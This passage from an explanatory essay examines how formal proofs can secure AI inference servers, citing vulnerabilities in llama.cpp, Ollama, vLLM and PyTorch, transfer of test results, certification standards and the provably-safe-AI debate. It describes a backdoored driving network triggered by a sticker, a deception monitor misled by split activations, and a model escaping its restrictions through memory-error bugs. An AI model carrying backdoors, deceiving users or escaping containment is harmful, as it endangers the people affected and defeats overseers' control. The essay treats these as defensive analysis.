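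| vLLM | November 2025 | A position supplied by a user lies outside an array | Memory safety |
| vLLM | 2025 | The cache confuses two different prompts | Functional equivalence to a server without a cache |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A fast reply reveals that a prompt is in the cache | Secret-independent duration |
| Triton Inference Server | August 2025 | Users can reach the server's private memory | Memory safety for the later steps only |
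| PyTorch | April 2025 | A model file can run commands despite a restricted loading mode | None of these |
| GPUs from AMD and others | January 2024 | A program can read data that another left on the GPU | None of these, for the server's code |

These are examples of different faults, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is.

llama.cpp and Ollama are popular programs for running language models on one's own computer. Both read model files in a format called GGUF. One of the llama.cpp faults is the mistake in `load` again. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a file could declare dimensions for which llama.cpp computed a size of, for example, 4 MB instead of exabytes. With 64-bit sizes, for instance, 2⁶⁴ + 2²² bytes wraps to 2²², or about 4 MB.

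Ollama's loader is written in Go, a memory-safe language. But The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) traces the fault to Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses the language's guarantees much as an `unsafe` block does in Rust. If a file declared more data than it contained, the server read memory beyond its buffer. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* lists API keys and other users' conversations among the data that could leak.

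Developers normally fix such faults one at a time and can miss some. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* had described an earlier overflow in the same file as the llama.cpp header fault. The developers fixed that overflow, but the fix "overlooked some areas", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026).

vLLM, which can accept sparse tensors from users, had a similar flaw. A sparse tensor stores only the nonzero numbers and their positions. To expand it, the program writes each number to its position in an array of zeros, so a 7 at position 2 of a four-entry vector gives [0, 0, 7, 0]. With position 9, the program would write outside the array. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, PyTorch 2.8 turned off its check of these positions by default, and vLLM didn't add its own. vLLM's first fix only disabled the feature by default. Seven months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) reported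 the same missing check on servers with the feature enabled.

An attempt to prove memory safety would have exposed both incomplete fixes. It would also have settled whether PyTorch or vLLM was responsible for the check. If the contract of PyTorch's function requires valid positions, a verifier rejects every call in vLLM that isn't proved to supply them. Such proofs are practical for at least some real decoders. In 2026, Jonathan Protzenko of Google proved that an unchecked array access in a Rust decoder for JPEG XL images always stays within bounds, according to de Moura's *Lean*.

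Memory safety doesn't guarantee that a server keeps running. Openwall's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026) lists memory exhaustion alongside out-of-bounds reads. A loader can request all the machine's memory and still use only memory it owns. A proof that rules this out must bound allocation, for example by showing that the loader never requests more than the length of the file plus a fixed amount.

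Other faults violate equivalence to a reference but not memory safety. vLLM finds stored blocks in its cache by their hash, a short number computed from the text. Two texts can have the same hash, and vLLM may then reuse results from the wrong one. An attacker who knew another user's prompt could cause this deliberately, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183*. All the memory accesses are legal, but the output differs from that of a server without a cache, so a proof of equivalence would fail.

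Red Hat recommends a stronger hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. Such texts must exist because there are more possible texts than 256-bit numbers. To prove equivalence for every input, the software would therefore have to compare the texts themselves. Otherwise, the proof has to assume that no collision occurs. Neither proof would rule out the timing leak through cached prompts that OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) describes.

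Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of faults in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the GPU language Triton. An error message revealed the name of a private memory region, and the server did not check whether a user was allowed to access that region. Neither fault is a memory error, because the server reads and writes memory it owns. However, an attacker could then corrupt pointers in the region and cause out-of-bounds accesses. A memory-safety proof that held for any contents of the region would rule out those accesses, but proving that unauthorized users cannot access the region requires a theorem about access rights.

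None of the three kinds of proof covers PyTorch's fault. PyTorch's older model format is based on pickle, so the loader runs instructions from the file. A restricted mode was supposed to load only the weights, and according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) reports that before version 2.6, a file could run commands in this mode too. One could try to prove that the restricted mode never runs commands from a file, but no such proof is possible for the unrestricted mode, which can run them by design. The simplest protection is a format that contains only numbers and their descriptions, such as safetensors.

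The GPU fault LeftoverLocals shows that other programs on the machine also affect an AI system's security. Researchers at Trail of Bits found that a program could read data an earlier program had left in a GPU's fast local memory. On one AMD card, about 181 MB leaked for each query to a model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer. The spying program isn't memory-safe, because it reads uninitialised memory, but attackers have no reason to verify their own code. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* attributes the problem to insufficient clearing of memory and offers a new operating mode that stops programs from sharing the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them.

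### Making tests count for the deployed program

Developers often test a model with one program and serve it with another, which may use different GPU kernels, more devices and a cache. The test results carry over only by an argument like this:

1. In tests, the reference program behaved acceptably on certain inputs.
2. For every permitted input, the deployed program gives the same output as the reference.
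3. The deployed program therefore behaves acceptably on those inputs too.

Without the second step, the tests are evidence only about the reference. Someone who tested GPT-J in its original software would have learned little about the model that vLLM ran with the wrong rotary embedding. The cache collision is even harder to find by testing, because the answer to one user's prompt depends on what another user has sent.

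Memory errors can also break the second step. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) lists corrupted model weights as one possible result of the llama.cpp fault in restoring a saved cache. A server with corrupted weights runs a model that nobody has tested, even if every GPU kernel is correct.

How much evidence carries over depends on the grade of equivalence. Every recorded answer carries over exactly if the equivalence is bitwise and the sampler uses the same random numbers. With bounded equivalence, individual answers may change, but one can still put an upper limit on how often bad answers occur.

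Suppose someone has proved that, for every text, each logit in the deployed program is within δ of the corresponding logit in the reference. When softmax turns the logits into probabilities, these differences multiply the numerator of a token's probability by at most e^δ and divide the denominator by at most e^δ, so the token is at most e^(2δ) times as likely as in the reference. An answer of T tokens is therefore at most e^(2δT) times as likely. The same limit applies to the total probability of any set of answers of up to T tokens, such as all the harmful ones.

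| δ | Largest factor for 500 tokens | Harmful answers, if the reference gives 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | at most 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | at most 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | no useful limit |

The calculation assumes that the server samples directly from these probabilities. If the server always picks the top token instead, its choice is guaranteed to stay the same only when that token leads by more than 2δ. An error bound that looks small for one matrix product can be too large for a long answer, because each token affects all the later ones.

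Some safety methods also examine the network's internal values. For example, a monitor might read the vectors inside a language model to detect deception. Proving that the final outputs are equivalent isn't enough for such a monitor. When two devices split `layer` by columns, device A holds [−3, 2] and device B holds [9, −3] before they add their results. A monitor trained on the complete vector, [6, −1], would get a wrong reading from either device, although the final output, [6, 0], is correct. The equivalence theorem therefore has to cover every value the monitor uses.

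Operators also change models on purpose. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which produces a different function from the one developers trained. The sensible reference is then the quantized model, and developers need to repeat their safety tests on it. They also need to repeat the tests if the deployed system has a different system prompt or gives the model additional tools, because these change the model's inputs.

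### What aviation and car standards require

Certification also relies on evidence that the finished program matches what engineers tested. The main software standard in aviation, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be and requires the most evidence when a failure could cause a crash.

Among other things, engineers must check the source code's worst-case execution time, memory use, arithmetic overflow and use of uninitialised variables. They must also show that the compiled program meets its requirements. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. Proofs of the bounds, time and output properties of `layer` would fit this scheme well.

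DO-178C fits a trained network less well because it calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody wrote a requirement for a weight such as the −2 in the first row of W. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this in guidance on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The guidance requires a transfer argument from applicants, who must show that converting, optimising and implementing a trained model has not harmed the properties they established for it. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

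The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been working on a joint standard for learned functions in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Valot and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still in preparation, and they defined semantics preservation with such rules in mind. For an accuracy requirement like the one in their helicopter example, a proof of bounded equivalence would be stronger evidence than their tests, and the requirement does not need bitwise equivalence.

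ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics and software of cars. If programs of different importance share a computer, engineers must show that a fault in one can't disturb another through memory, timing or the data they exchange. The standard recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels, but doesn't require it. In December 2024, ISO published a companion document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which is a publicly available specification and not a full international standard.

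These documents treat the code and the learned function as separate problems. An engineer who proves that the braking network's code is correct still has to justify the training data and show that the network recognises pedestrians well enough.

### A harmful model on correct code

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the training data for the car's network. The network's three inputs now indicate whether an obstacle, a clear road and a certain sticker are present (1) or absent (0). Training produced the weights W = [[5, 0, −5], [0, 5, 5]], with b = [0, 0].

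| Situation | Input x | Score for braking | Score for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | [1, 0, 0] | 5 | 0 |
| Clear road | [0, 1, 0] | 0 | 5 |
| Obstacle with sticker | [1, 0, 1] | 0 | 5 |

The car drives into the obstacle when there is a sticker on it, even though `layer` stays within its arrays, finishes within its time limit and returns exactly what the reference returns.

If the reference network has a backdoor, the equivalence proof guarantees that the deployed network has it too, because every verified compiler step and GPU kernel must preserve it. If testers never showed the reference network the sticker that triggers the backdoor, their results still apply to the network in the car, but they leave the backdoor undetected there as well. Similarly, a language model that deceives its users would still deceive them when run on a verified server. The proof does help testers who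 find the backdoor in the reference, since they then know that the deployed network also has it.

### How far can proof extend?

Some researchers want to use proofs to defend against harmful AI systems. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). However intelligent such a system becomes, the paper says, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible".

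They propose demanding a proof before acting on an AI system's advice. For example, the system might design a program and supply a proof that the program never opens a certain valve above a certain pressure. A small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof, so the system's motives don't matter. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to machines in the physical world. In a talk from the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the goal as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

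Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He accepts that engineers can prove narrow properties of code and gives the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% risk of failure to about 40%.

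Dickson considers most serious threats from AI even harder to model than a landing. To prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful, one would need to predict what any given sequence does in a human body. A buyer would also have to establish that their machine is the one the proof describes.

Omohundro replied that testing is inadequate against an adversary. If a server handles a million randomly chosen requests without failing, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million requests of the same kind. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one input that works. Omohundro also argued that it doesn't matter if most existing programs can't be verified, because engineers can design new ones with proofs in mind. He described the aim as protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware, against attacks by AI.

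That is a narrower goal than proving that an AGI behaves well, and results from 2026 support it. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs and the GPU checker TensorLean both exposed bugs that extensive testing had missed. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, which would make such proofs easy to produce. That prediction has largely come true for code.

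However, the same results support Dickson's main point. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought the hard part was modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm. Anthropic and Theorem could work on so many libraries partly because they took their specifications from existing fuzz tests, which required no definition of harm. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and argues from information theory that any specification of a concept like harm must be incomplete.

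Some useful theorems fall between those about code and those about harm. For example, one could prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a given list. The proof involves only comparing strings, so it requires no model of the human body. But if the list contains only GATTACA, the machine may still make GATTACC, even if that sequence is harmful. Biologists have to decide which sequences belong on the list, because the proof doesn't show whether the list is complete.

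Physical models can also be good enough when the system is simple. Teuber and colleagues proved that a robot with a limited error in its speed never hits a wall. As Dickson would point out, the theorem is about equations of motion, and its guarantee doesn't apply if the real error exceeds the limit. But engineers can measure that error and set the limit well above it. Nobody knows how to measure and limit the effects of a chatbot's advice in the same way.

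Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, makes three objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". Proofs about the surrounding code avoid the problem of size because they hold for all weights. Hatfield-Dodds is right that rounding can invalidate a theorem, as the example with 10⁸ showed, but "completely irrelevant" is too strong, because Racer ignores rounding and still found dozens of real bugs in GPU kernels.

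The second objection is to proposals that combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds writes that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone now has to show that the model matches reality. Dickson makes a similar argument, and none of the 2026 results resolves the objection.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ordinary software can't compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A system that only gives advice also doesn't stay that way, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying that action out.

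This last objection applies to the position Tegmark has since taken. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using neural networks to write formally verified programs and deploying those programs instead of the networks. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent the networks are, the larger the share of their learned knowledge people will be able to extract. If so, superintelligent AI might be easier to control than expected.

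Tegmark's evidence came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which language models had to write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI agents have since verified far larger programs. But all 12,504 tasks start from a finished specification, and nobody has a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that AI can extract a network's ability to recognise a pedestrian.

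The British research agency ARIA also gives software a prominent place in its work on provable safety. Ammann's (2026) programme thesis for ARIA starts from the observation that AI agents write software faster than people can check it. The programme also aims to extend AI-enabled modelling and verification to science, engineering and decision-making.

Verified code could also help contain a harmful model. The model's tokens are inputs to the server and to the tools it uses, so the model could try to escape its restrictions by finding a sequence that triggers a memory error. A proof that covers every possible sequence rules this out, however intelligent the model is. The proof doesn't restrict actions the model already has permission to take. An agent that may send emails can send a fraudulent one without exploiting a bug, and a rule against fraudulent emails runs into the same difficulty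 as a rule against harmful DNA.
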